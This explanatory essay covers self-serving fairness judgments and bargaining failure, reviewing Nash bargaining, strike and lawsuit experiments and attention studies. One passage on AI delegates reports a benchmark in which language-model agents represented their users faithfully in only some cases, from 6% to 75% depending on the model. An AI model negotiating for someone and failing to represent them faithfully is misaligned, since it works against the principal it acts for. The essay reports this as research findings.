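# Self-serving fairness judgments and bargaining impasse in people and AI agents

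## Bargaining, fairness ideals and the puzzle of impasse

Bargaining is the process by which parties who can gain from cooperating decide how to share the gain. Business partners bargain over profits, unions and employers over wages, and the two sides of a lawsuit over a settlement. Most of them want a good deal for themselves, but most also have a view about what would be fair, and that view often favours the person who holds it. A fairness judgment is self-serving (some authors prefer "egocentric") when it shifts towards one side because the person making it is on that side, though that person may be sincere.

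Self-serving fairness judgments can do harm even when they are sincere. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed a series of settlement experiments and a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards, and concluded that this bias is an important cause of failed negotiations. Companies and researchers have since begun to let AI systems bargain for people, but it is unclear whether those systems judge fairness as people do, or whose side their judgments favour.

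### A bargaining problem with $60 at stake

Suppose Ruth and Omar finish a joint project for a client. Ruth did 70% of the work and Omar did 30%, and neither disputes those figures. The client will pay them $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise, each gets $20 and the other $60 is lost.

Ruth and Omar face a bargaining problem as defined in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the paper that founded the mathematical theory of bargaining. They can collaborate for mutual benefit, and can do so in more than one way. If only one division were possible, they would have nothing to discuss. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the standard formal version. It consists of all the payoffs the parties could reach by agreement, here every pair of amounts that adds up to $100 or less, and each party's disagreement payoff, which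 is what they receive if there is no agreement. Ruth and Omar each have a disagreement payoff of $20.

The surplus is the total available by agreement minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs, which here is $100 − ($20 + $20) = $60. Ruth and Omar together lose this amount if they fail to agree. If Ruth gets x dollars, Omar gets 100 − x, so both do better than $20 whenever x is between 20 and 80. A deal that gives Ruth $79 and Omar $21 is in that range, and so is the reverse, so they can agree that a deal is better than no deal and still disagree about which deal to make.

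An impasse is a failure to agree when some agreement would have left every party materially better off. Walking away from the $100 project is an impasse because some divisions would give both partners more than $20. If the project paid only $35, no division could do that, and walking away would be sensible. An impasse is easy to cause because, as Kıbrıs points out, a deal needs everyone's consent, so any one party can impose the disagreement payoffs on all the others by refusing.

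The word "materially" matters too, because Omar might prefer $20 and his self-respect to $25 and the feeling that Ruth has cheated him. He would still have less money than he could have had, and so would she.

### Two impartial rules and two different answers

A fairness ideal is a general rule for what division is fair. A fairness judgment is a statement about one case, such as "Ruth should get $70". Two ideals are common in research on bargaining. Under equal division, each party receives the same share, so Ruth and Omar get $50 each. Under proportional division, each party's share matches its share of the contributions, so Ruth gets $70 and Omar gets $30.

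| | Ruth receives | Omar receives | Ruth's gain over no deal | Omar's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $50 | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| Proportional division | $70 | $30 | $50 | $10 |
| No agreement | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

Both divisions benefit both partners, and both rules are impartial because neither refers to Ruth or Omar by name. Bargaining theorists make this idea precise with an axiom that Kıbrıs describes, called anonymity. It requires that the bargainers' identities not affect the outcome, so if two bargainers swap positions, their payoffs swap too. Proportional division also meets this requirement if the swap includes the work they did, because Omar would get the $70 if he had done 70% of the work. A rule like "Ruth gets $70 whoever did the work" does not meet it.

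People can favor an impartial rule for self-interested reasons. Ruth gets $20 more under proportional division than under equal division, and Omar gets $20 less. A disinterested stranger could also argue that pay should follow work, but Ruth may have chosen that argument partly because of the $20. We can't tell from the rule alone whether she did. Other divisions are also possible. Someone who returned $20 to each partner and applied the 70:30 ratio only to the $60 surplus would give Ruth $62 and Omar $38, so even people who agree that contributions should count can disagree about the split.

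Nash's own solution rests on neither ideal. He asked what two rational bargainers should expect to get, and laid down a few conditions on the answer. The bargainers should not settle on a deal when another deal would be better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. And if they would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options drop out. From these conditions he proved that the solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no agreement. For Ruth and Omar, if each values every dollar equally, the product is

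(x − 20) × (80 − x),

which reaches its highest value, 900, at x = 50. The proportional split scores only 50 × 10 = 500.

Nash's solution and equal division give the same answer here for different reasons, and a small change to the example makes their answers differ. Suppose that without a deal Ruth would get $40 and Omar nothing. The surplus is still $60, and equal division still gives each of them $50. Nash's solution now gives Ruth $70 and Omar $30, because she would get more than he would without a deal. Her 70% share of the work doesn't affect the result. Kıbrıs notes that Nash's model treats any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement payoffs as the same problem, however different they are in other respects, and that critics have objected to this. The model therefore ignores who did the work. Economists have a rationale for this, which is that the effort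 is already spent when the parties start to talk and no division will bring it back, but many people would find that a strange reason not to count Ruth's work.

### Why a failure to agree is a puzzle

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. He reasoned that two such people "would simply agree" to the solution. If Ruth and Omar care only about money and know all the facts, then whenever they part with $20 each, both know they could both have done better.

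Deals reached only after a long dispute are also puzzling. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that the parties to a strike or lawsuit would be better off settling on the same terms without the protracted dispute. A union and an employer who settle on a 4% rise after a six-week strike could have agreed to the same 4% at the start and kept six weeks of wages and output. Babcock, Loewenstein and Sunstein (2000), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, add that bargaining failures are harder to understand because negotiations tend to last a long time and give the parties ample opportunity to talk.

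Negotiations often break down, but it is hard to say how many of the breakdowns are impasses in the strict sense. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, asked people about their most recent negotiation, and 29% of those negotiations had ended without agreement. They also cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, in which the figure was 55%. But some of those buyers and sellers will have had no price that suited both. Schweinsberg and colleagues also use "impasse" more broadly than the definition above, to include breakdowns that one or both parties wanted. They asked people about their latest failed negotiation and, from the answers, classed 44% of the failures as ones that neither side had wanted.

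Researchers usually offer four explanations.

- **Private information:** each side knows things about its own position that the other does not, and may hold out to show that its position is strong.
- **Tough tactics:** a bargainer commits to an extreme demand in the hope that the other side will give way, and sometimes the other side does not.
- **Over-optimism:** each side expects too much from having no deal, for instance because both expect to win in court.
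- **Differing views of fairness:** each side refuses what it regards as an unfair share, and the two sides do not regard the same shares as unfair.

Economists have worked out the private-information account in most detail. Its central result, which Ausubel and colleagues credit to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. If they cannot be sure that any price would suit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever trade would benefit them. Each has a reason to misstate what the good is worth to them, so some beneficial trades fail. In a standard example, where each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best possible procedure loses 16% of the potential gains. When both parties know for certain that a beneficial price exists, this problem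 disappears, because they can set a price in the range that suits both. Ruth and Omar are in that position, so private information about money cannot explain a failure to agree between them. Real disputes are seldom so clear, and Babcock and colleagues warn that the account is difficult to test in the field because good measures of what each side did not know are rare.

If Ruth and Omar were over-optimistic and each expected $55 from a breakdown, no division of $100 could satisfy both. However, Yildiz (2011) reviews the theory in *Bargaining with Optimism* and finds that optimism lasting throughout the talks cannot by itself produce long delays.

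People can also overestimate their own contribution, which can affect what they consider fair. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, tested this on 95 pairs of participants in Lausanne. Each participant took a general knowledge quiz, and the pair's combined ranking earned it either 20 or 39 Swiss francs. The two then had ten minutes to agree on how to divide the money, or neither received any of it. Half the participants took an easy quiz, which tends to make people think they did better than others, and half took a hard one, which has the opposite effect. Bargaining failed in 15% of the easy-quiz pairs and 4% of the hard-quiz pairs. Those who took the easy quiz also disagreed more about what division a neutral arbitrator would call fair.

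The numbers are small (the percentages work out at about seven pairs against two), and all the easy-quiz failures came from pairs with the smaller sum to divide. Even so, these people knew how much money there was and that they would lose it if they didn't agree. They did not know how much each had contributed, because the experimenters told them only which of the two had done better.

Ruth and Omar do not have even that uncertainty, because they know the sum, the disagreement payoffs and who did what. Tactics and fairness are therefore the likely sources of any impasse. If Ruth will take no less than $70 and Omar no less than $50, their demands add up to $120 and the $60 surplus is lost, whether or not either of them is biased. An observer who saw only the demands could not tell whether Ruth believed hers was fair. She might be posturing, which means claiming that a division is fair to gain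 an advantage, without believing the claim.

### Bargaining through a delegate

People often have someone else bargain for them. The party whose interests are at stake is the principal, and the person or machine that bargains for it is the delegate. Lawyers, estate agents and union officials act as delegates, and language-model agents increasingly do too. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text, and a language-model agent is such a model set up to take actions or negotiate as well as answer questions. A firm that uses one writes instructions for it instead of bargaining directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares those instructions to a contract between principal and delegate.

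Such delegation already happens with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. The employees later rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, and the average was close to the midpoint. The project shows that agents can close deals, but it gives little evidence of how they behave in a hard dispute, because this was a friendly market among colleagues with $100 each to spend. An agent can also close a deal without serving its principal well. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations in which models act for a user, models represented the user faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

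Language-model agents also miss deals. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a single model took the parts of three representatives, who each had to earn as much as possible for the group they spoke for. One of them made a single offer, which took effect only if all three voted for it. In 60 games, the representatives passed a plan that benefited every group only 6 times. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, the figure rose to 31. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups. The failures occurred because proposers offered plans that came at another group's expense, and that group's representative voted them down. The surplus in these games could be lost without any agent holding a view about fairness, so a missed agreement, whether between AI agents or people, is not by itself evidence that they disagreed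 about what is fair.

This raises three questions. When is a fairness judgment biased, rather than merely convenient for the person who makes it? When do views about fairness, biased or honest, stop people from reaching a deal that would benefit them all? And do AI agents show the same pattern when they bargain on someone else's behalf?

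## What makes a fairness judgment self-serving

A fairness judgment is self-serving if the same person or AI agent, given the same facts but the other role, would have called something less favourable to the original side fair. Suppose Ruth tells Omar that her fair share of the $100 is $70. Her judgment is self-serving if, in Omar's place, she would have said that a fair share for Ruth was less than $70. The figure isn't biased just because it favours her, since she might have given the same answer in either role.

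The comparison changes only the judge's role. In both roles, one partner did 70% of the work, and the question is how much that partner should get. If Ruth would say $70 in either role, she holds a principle that happens to benefit her. If she would say $70 in her own role but $55 in Omar's, her role has shifted her judgment by $15, even if she would sincerely believe each figure.

Some definitions also include a cause. *Self‐serving biases*, a laboratory study of employers and employees, describes the bias as one in which people "subconsciously alter their perceptions" of what is fair to suit their own interests. Defining the bias by comparison leaves the cause open, which is useful because researchers disagree about what the cause is.

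### The role gap

Call the partner who did 70% of the work the major partner, and let F be the amount that a given person would call fair for that partner. The person's bias is then

F (as the major partner) − F (as the minor partner).

Nobody can observe both terms at once. Ruth's $70 is the first, but the second might be $70, $50 or any other amount, so one judgment in one role can't show whether she is biased. Asking Ruth to imagine herself as Omar helps only a little, because she remembers her first answer and may want to be consistent.

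Researchers therefore assign people to the two roles at random, give everyone the same facts, and subtract one group's average answer from the other's to get the role gap. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should contain much the same mix of fairness principles, so the gap estimates the average bias.

The difference between the two groups' averages doesn't identify the biased individuals, and people who lean towards the other side can cancel out people who lean towards their own. It also doesn't show which group's judgments have shifted. If major partners say $68 on average and minor partners say $56, the gap is $12, but outsiders with no stake might agree with either group or choose an amount in between.

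### Ten hours' work against seven

In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) credit the psychologists Messick and Sentis with the first explicit study of this bias, in 1979. Messick and Sentis asked people to imagine a job on which one person had worked 10 hours and another 7. The 7-hour worker had been paid $25, and participants were asked what the 10-hour worker should get. Those who imagined that they had worked the 10 hours themselves named $35.24 on average, $4.95 more than the average of $30.29 among those who imagined that someone else had.

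Under the two simplest rules, the 10-hour worker would get $25 (equal pay) or $35.71 (the same hourly rate). People judging their own 10 hours averaged very close to the full hourly rate, while people judging someone else's averaged about halfway between the two rules. A group split evenly between the rules would also average $30.36, so the result doesn't show that anyone thought the halfway point was fair. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) reviews later work by Messick and Sentis in which people who imagined working 7 hours were more than twice as likely to choose equal pay as people who imagined working 10.

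All of this involved imaginary work and money. Van Avermaet had already run a more realistic study in 1974, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe. Participants worked on a questionnaire for either 45 or 90 minutes and completed either three or six sections. They learned that another person had done the same or a different amount. Each then received $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, with instructions to take their own "share" and send the rest.

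Participants who had worked longer and completed more kept $4.68 on average, almost exactly the proportional share of two-thirds. Those who had done less on both counts kept $3.33, much closer to an equal share ($3.50) than to a proportional one ($2.33). When one person had worked longer and the other had completed more, participants kept $3.98 on average, 48 cents more than half.

The pattern resembles the one in the imaginary study, but it is weaker evidence of a biased judgment because, as Thompson and Loewenstein point out, nobody explicitly asked the participants to take a fair share. Someone who thought $3.50 was fair and wanted a little extra would also have kept $3.98.

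### Selfishness and optimism

Taking more than you believe is fair is selfishness, and it doesn't require a biased judgment of what is fair. Economists often study it with the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to split money with another when neither has earned it. Konow argues from numerous studies that people consider an equal split fair when nothing distinguishes the two parties. But in one experiment he reviews, the deciders kept 78% of $5 in real money. Many of them presumably knew they were taking more than their fair share.

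Konow tried to separate the two in an experiment published in 2000. Pairs of participants prepared letters for a mailing and earned money for a joint account. In one version, both members of a pair prepared the same number of letters, but one was arbitrarily credited at a higher rate per letter, for example 75 cents against 25. Konow considered an equal split fair because the work was equal. Outsiders, who received a fixed fee and so had no stake in the split, generally agreed, and 87% of them divided the money exactly in half. Participants who had the higher rate and decided the split themselves kept 59.2% of the money.

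Konow then gave these deciders an unexpected second task, dividing the earnings of two strangers in the same position. Deciders who had only been greedy should have split the money equally this time, because they had nothing to gain. Instead, the deciders gave 55.8% to the stranger with the higher rate. Konow concluded that about 60% of what they had earlier taken beyond half came from a mistaken belief that it was fair, and the rest from selfishness.

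The 60% is a rough figure. Some deciders may have repeated their earlier choice to look consistent, which would make it too high. Konow thinks it is more likely to be too low, partly because deciders who doubted that the other person existed could be selfish in the first task and fair in the second without feeling guilty.

A fairness judgment is about what ought to happen, whereas optimism is about what will happen. A plaintiff may think that $40,000 would be fair and still expect a hostile judge to award $25,000. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, therefore asked the people playing plaintiff and defendant in a mock lawsuit to predict the judge's award and to say what settlement would be fair, both before they negotiated. They rewarded accurate predictions but could not do the same for fairness judgments, which have no correct answer. Confusingly, the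 same paper defines self-serving bias in lawsuits as plaintiffs expecting more from a trial than defendants do. That is a difference between the two sides' forecasts, and it could exist even if they agreed entirely about what was fair.

A speaker's stated judgment can also change with their role because they are posturing. Collecting answers in private reduces the incentive to posture, but establishing that someone is sincere requires other tests.

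### Three hard cases

Suppose a hard worker has always favoured proportional pay, even when she was the slower partner, and would still favour it in Omar's place. Her judgment earns her money, but it isn't self-serving by the definition above.

But perhaps she came to favour proportional pay because she has usually done more of the work. Konow cites a survey of Belgian workers in which blue-collar workers tended to reward direct contributions and older people tended to defend seniority rights. With a different working life, she might have favoured a different principle. Whether she counts as biased then depends on how much of her life we change in the comparison. The comparison is clearer if we change only her role in the present dispute and treat the origin of her principles as a separate question. Otherwise almost any moral view learned from experience could count as biased.

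The second case is people who chose a role that fits their principles. Konow describes a study in which executives answered questions about the fairness of business practices. Residents of Toronto and Vancouver had already answered most of these questions for other researchers. The majority in each group gave the same verdict on most questions, but the share of people who called a practice unfair differed significantly on 82% of them, and each time the executives leaned towards the firm. Running a firm may have changed their views. But people who find such practices acceptable may also be more likely to become executives, and they would have given the same answers even if they had worked as shop assistants. A difference between groups who chose their roles is therefore not a clean measure of bias.

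In the third case, the two parties have different facts. If Omar never learned that Ruth worked through two weekends, he may name a lower figure for her without any bias, and would name a higher one if he knew. A test for self-serving bias therefore has to give both parties the same information.

People often choose which facts to learn. In *Fair Shares and Selective Attention*, Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2021) offered 767 people a choice of two articles, one about the role of luck in success and one about why high earners work longer hours. The article about luck was chosen by 56% of those with low incomes, compared with 36% of those with high incomes. Participants had chosen or inherited their positions, so the survey can't establish that income caused the choice. But if a person's role does affect what they look up, differences in knowledge can be part of the bias. "The same facts"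 should therefore mean the facts available to both parties, whether or not each party learned them.

### How a role can change the answer

A role can affect a judgment through the choice of rule, the weight given to the facts, or memory.

The choice of rule is easiest to see when two rules are equally easy to defend. In an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982), two players had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. Fifty tickets each would give them equal chances of winning. Giving 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player would give them equal expected winnings of $4. When both knew both prizes, the $20 player argued for equal tickets and the $5 player for equal expected winnings, and neither had to misremember or distort any fact to do so. But bargainers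 have a reason to argue this way even if they don't believe it, so the private answers that Messick and Sentis collected are better evidence that a person's role changes which rule they think is fair.

People can also agree on the rule but weigh the facts differently. Thompson and Loewenstein give the example of two people who produce the same output, although one of them worked much longer. Both may accept that pay should depend on contribution, but one measures contribution by hours and the other by output. Taking sides can also affect what people see. Thompson and Loewenstein cite a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a rough football game between their universities. The Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many infractions as their own, while the Dartmouth students saw about the same number on each side.

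Memory matters because people judge a case from what they can recall of it. Thompson and Loewenstein found that negotiators remembered more facts that favoured their own side than facts that favoured the other. Memory may also be one reason people overestimate their own contributions. Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked husbands and wives how much of the housework they each did, and a couple's two estimates generally added up to more than 100%. Suppose nobody had recorded Ruth's and Omar's work, and she believed she had done 80% of it while he believed he had done 40%. Both could apply proportional division honestly, and their claims would add up to $120.

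The problem of different facts also arises with housework. Each spouse is present for all of their own chores but only some of their partner's, so part of the excess may come from what each had a chance to see.

### When more information narrows the gap

Thompson and Loewenstein predicted that people who know more about a dispute will agree less about it, because each side can interpret the additional facts in its own favour. When there is only one obvious way to divide the money, there is little to interpret. In one of their experiments, some of the people playing a teachers' union received background information that a separate group of readers had judged neutral. They named a fair salary about $150 higher than union players who had not received it. The information did not significantly change the figure named by people playing the school board.

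Konow was more hopeful, arguing that information reduces bias when it lets people work out what each should get. He reanalysed nine earlier experiments in which two parties had real money at stake. His main evidence came from lottery-ticket experiments like Roth and Murnighan's. The player with the $20 prize averaged 48% of the tickets when neither player knew the other's prize, and 33% when both knew both prizes. The second figure is closer to the 20% that would equalise their expected winnings.

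The outcome depended heavily on which player knew both prizes. The $20 player still received 46% of the tickets when only that player knew, but 36% when only the $5 player knew. Konow infers that the information did little to make the advantaged player more generous, but gave the disadvantaged player a reason to hold out for more. Talks failed in 28% of pairs when only the $5 player knew both prizes, compared with 11% when neither did.

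Konow counts the move towards equal expected winnings as a reduction in bias because he takes that to be the fair outcome, reasoning that people care about money and tickets are only a means to it. Someone who thought each player deserved an equal chance would say the extra information had made the outcome less fair. The deals recorded in the experiments show that information can change a settlement, but they are weaker evidence that it made anyone's judgment more impartial, because deals depend on bargaining as well as on beliefs.

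Konow also compares two experiments on fairness judgments. In one, by Gächter and Riedl, participants read that the better scorer on a quiz had previously received twice the other's salary. Winners then put the winner's fair share at 64%, and losers put it at 62%. In the other, a lawsuit experiment with 27 pages of testimony and no such precedent, the two sides differed by about 20 percentage points. Konow concludes that ambiguous facts widen the gap and an independent statement of fair shares narrows it. The experiments differed in other ways too. Still, this would explain why Thompson and Loewenstein's background information made matters worse, because it gave each side more arguments but no guidance on how much weight they deserved.

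The size of the stake seems to matter less than whether people have one at all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Konow reports that proposers claimed 57% of $10 and 56% of $100. In his letter-writing experiment, when the two participants had prepared different numbers of letters, outsiders with no stake divided the money almost exactly in proportion to the work. Deciders who were dividing their own earnings had contributed 52% of the work on average and kept 64% of the money.

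### Motive or attention

Researchers disagree about why a role has these effects. One explanation is that people are motivated to take a favourable view of their case because it lets them seek more money and still think of themselves as fair. Konow explains his results this way, using the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people relieve the discomfort of conflicting facts by changing either the facts or their beliefs.

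The other explanation is that people notice and remember more about their own side. Ross and Sicoly found that people also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments with their spouse. This makes sense if people remember their own actions best, but a wish to look good can't easily explain it. Thompson and Loewenstein's results pointed towards memory, but they did not rule out motive and noted that the two are generally hard to separate.

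Amasino and colleagues tested the role of attention directly. Participants earned money by answering questions, and half of them, chosen at random, earned three times as much per correct answer as the others. Some participants then divided the joint earnings of a high-rate and a low-rate worker. At first, they were one of the two workers themselves. Before each decision, they had six seconds to uncover figures on a screen, which showed either how many questions each worker had answered correctly or how much money each had earned, which also depended on the pay rate.

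High-rate deciders spent relatively more time on the money figures. They kept 62% of the total, while low-rate deciders kept 50%. The researchers then ran the experiment with new participants and limited how long each kind of figure could stay open. High-rate deciders kept 59% when they had more time to look at the correct answers and 64% when they had more time for the money. Low-rate deciders kept about 52% in both cases. Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2024) likewise conclude in the journal version that advantage affects attention and that attention affects how people divide the money.

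These results are consistent with both explanations. The pay rates were assigned at random, so having the high rate must have caused the difference in attention, and a wish for more money is one plausible reason. But the difference grew gradually over 20 decisions and continued when the deciders later divided money between two strangers and were paid a fixed £1 themselves. Amasino and colleagues think the deciders had formed a habit.

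The decisions about strangers are also the study's best evidence about fairness judgments, because selfishness could no longer directly affect those decisions. When deciders could look at whatever they wanted, those who had been on the high rate gave 56% to the high-rate stranger, and those who had been on the low rate gave 52%. This difference was about a third of what it had been when their own money was at stake.

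## Self-serving judgments and failed settlements

If a person's role shifts their idea of a fair share by a few percentage points, they might still compromise, even if reluctantly. To find out, researchers have had people in opposite roles bargain with each other and checked whether the pairs who disagreed most about fairness had the most trouble settling.

### Strikes in the laboratory

Thompson and Loewenstein ran an early test with 21 pairs of business students. In each pair, one student represented the union at a small steel firm and the other management. Both read the same five-page case, and each privately wrote down a "fair wage from the vantage point of a neutral third party".

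They then exchanged written wage offers without speaking, and each exchange counted as one day. If the offers met or crossed, the wage was the midpoint between them. After two days without a deal, a strike began, and its cost to both sides rose faster the longer it lasted. The students had a reason to avoid a strike because their course grade depended on how well they did compared with others in the same role. Their answers about fairness did not affect the grade.

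The union students called $10.61 fair on average, and the management students $10.46. This role gap of 15 cents looks small, but pairs with larger gaps had longer strikes. The line that best fitted the data was

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage),

so a gap of 15 cents went with about two extra days.

Under the rules of the case, the 15 cents between the two sides' fair wages was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. The union therefore lost about as much by striking as the 15 cents was worth to it, and management lost almost twice as much as the 15 cents was worth to it.

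The same equation also predicts a strike of 5.4 days for two students who agree exactly on the fair wage, so most of the average strike must have had causes other than disagreement about fairness. Because the students gave their judgments before the talks, a long strike can't have caused the disagreement. But stubbornness might lead a student both to name an extreme wage as fair and to refuse to compromise.

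In the second experiment, 90 pairs bargained over a teacher's salary between $24,000 and $26,000. This time each side saw both sides' payoffs and strike costs and took a short quiz on them, so private information about money could not explain a strike. Only four pairs avoided a strike, and the average pair took 9.9 days to agree.

Half the pairs said what salary they thought was fair before the talks, and half said so afterwards. Among pairs asked beforehand, the union players averaged $25,250 and the school board players $24,895, a gap of $355. Among pairs asked afterwards, the gap was $170. The correlation between the gap and the length of a strike was 0.50 for judgments made before the talks and 0.07 for those made after, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Thompson and Loewenstein suggested that bargaining may moderate people's views, or that people may adjust their views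 to fit the deal they reached. Either way, a researcher who asks about fairness only after a dispute will probably underestimate how far apart the parties were when it began.

Several of their predictions failed. They expected more background information to lengthen strikes, but it didn't, even though it raised the union players' idea of a fair salary and made the obvious compromise less popular. Of the pairs who had the information, 22% settled at exactly $25,000, compared with 43% of the pairs who did not. They also expected the smallest gap when strikes cost both sides the same, because splitting the difference would then look natural. The gap was smallest when strikes cost the teachers more, at $164, compared with $217 when the costs were equal and $404 when strikes cost the board more.

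In a surprise test after the talks, players who had received the background information recalled an average of 4.2 facts favouring their own side and 3.5 favouring the other. Board players who recalled relatively more for their own side also named lower salaries as fair. Union players showed the matching pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. Players rated the facts they recalled for each side as equally important, so the experiment supported selective memory but not biased weighting. However, players may have remembered their own side's facts better simply because they had spent days defending that side before the test.

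### A motorcycle accident and a $100,000 claim

Lawsuits raise the same puzzle as strikes. Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, cite an estimate that 95% of civil disputes settle and ask why the other 5% do not. Litigation can be very costly. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, mention a study of asbestos suits in which plaintiffs received only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent.

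Both papers report experiments with a simulated lawsuit over a road accident. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules of the later experiment. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. The two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows that the other has read them. They predict the Texas judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and say what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. The defendant then receives $10 to bargain with, and each dollar stands for $10,000 of the claim.

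The talks consist of six five-minute rounds. In each round, both sides submit bids simultaneously. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, each side owes $5,000 in legal fees and the talks continue. If all six rounds fail, the judge's actual award of $30,560 takes effect and each side's fees total $25,000.

An impasse therefore left the plaintiff with $5,560 and cost the defendant $55,560. Both would have done better with any first-round settlement between those amounts, but neither knew what the judge had decided.

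The participants in the 1993 experiment were undergraduates and law students at two universities. Their forecasts of the award and their fairness judgments both leaned towards their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted failure to settle. Konow reported a difference of about 20 percentage points in fairness judgments for a lawsuit of this kind, which would be about $20,000 on a claim of this size. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that the litigants seemed to care more about getting what they saw as a fair settlement than about getting the most money they could expect. That is a strong claim, because people who care only about money can also fail to settle if their forecasts differ enough.

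### How far apart forecasts can be

Let P be the award that the plaintiff expects and D the award that the defendant expects. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs that the plaintiff and the defendant can still avoid by settling now. Suppose both care only about money and neither minds risk. Going to court is worth P − c₁ to the plaintiff, who will accept any settlement of at least that much. The defendant expects court to cost D + c₂ and will pay anything up to that amount. Some settlement suits both exactly when P − c₁ is no greater than D + c₂, which is the same as

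P − D ≤ c₁ + c₂.

A deal is possible if the plaintiff's forecast exceeds the defendant's by no more than the combined costs they can still save by settling. Fees they have already paid don't count.

This condition can fail even when the forecasts are unbiased. Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, describe a 1984 model by Priest and Klein in which both sides make honest, random errors. A case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate happens to exceed the defendant's by enough to outweigh the trial costs and any dislike of risk, both of which favour settling. Self-serving bias makes a trial more likely because it tends to push the two forecasts apart in every case.

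Evidence from other disputes suggests that such gaps can be large. Thompson and Loewenstein mention a classroom lawsuit in which the median plaintiff put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 75% and the median defendant put it at 55%. In an all-or-nothing claim for $100,000, the expected awards implied by those estimates would differ by $20,000. They also cite a study of arbitration in which the arbitrator had to choose one of two final offers. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 136%.

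Suppose the plaintiff in the accident case expects $45,000 and the defendant expects $25,000. Each can save $25,000 in fees by settling in the first round, but at most $5,000 by settling in the last.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fees the two sides can still avoid | $50,000 | $10,000 at most |
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $20,000 | $40,000 or more |
| Most the defendant will pay | $50,000 | $30,000 or less |
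| Is a deal possible on money alone? | Yes | No |

A gap of $20,000 can thus explain why a pair that failed to settle in the early rounds also fails to settle in the last one, but not why they didn't settle earlier. Money and forecasts alone would rule out a deal in the first round only if the forecasts were more than $50,000 apart, half the entire claim.

Fairness is one possible explanation. If the plaintiff thinks $45,000 is fair and will take no less, and the defendant thinks $25,000 is fair and will pay no more, they will fail to settle in every round, however much they could save in fees. But haggling could also cause early failures. The plaintiff might hold out for $48,000 in the first round and the defendant for $22,000, each hoping the other will give way, until they have spent the fees they could have saved. The early failures therefore show that something besides forecasts contributes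 to impasse, but not that it is fairness. Forecasts and fairness judgments were also biased in the same direction, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing pairs.

### Learning the role before or after the evidence

The 1993 experiment has the same weakness as the laboratory strikes, which is that stubborn people might both make extreme judgments and refuse to settle. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* reports an experiment designed to deal with this. In one condition, participants learned their role and then read the testimony, predicted the award, judged what was fair and negotiated. In the other, they read the testimony and wrote down both judgments before they learned which side they were on. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained. (A researcher could run the same design on a language model by naming its side before or after giving it the case file.)

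Babcock and colleagues found that people who learned their role before reading the evidence settled less often than those who learned it afterward. Stubbornness can't explain the difference, because stubborn people should be equally common in both groups. Autor adds that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how differently the two sides saw the case. This is what one would expect if learning the role early reduced settlements by changing how people read the evidence.

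The design assumes that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate you have already made. Someone who has read the file as a neutral and written down $30,000 will find it awkward to demand $60,000 ten minutes later. But the two conditions then differed in more than how people read the file. Those who learned their role late had also written down a neutral figure, and some of their extra willingness to settle may have come from commitment to that figure. The comparison could also understate the total effect of bias, because people in both conditions could still become biased after learning their role. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) later used the same lawsuit to test a remedy in which litigants listed the weaknesses in their own case.

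### A replication with a much smaller effect

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the role-timing experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role before reading the case again settled less often than those who learned it afterwards, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. The researchers also analysed the new data with Bayesian methods, which measure how far evidence should shift belief between competing hypotheses, and found that most of the credibility went to the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged their replication successful.

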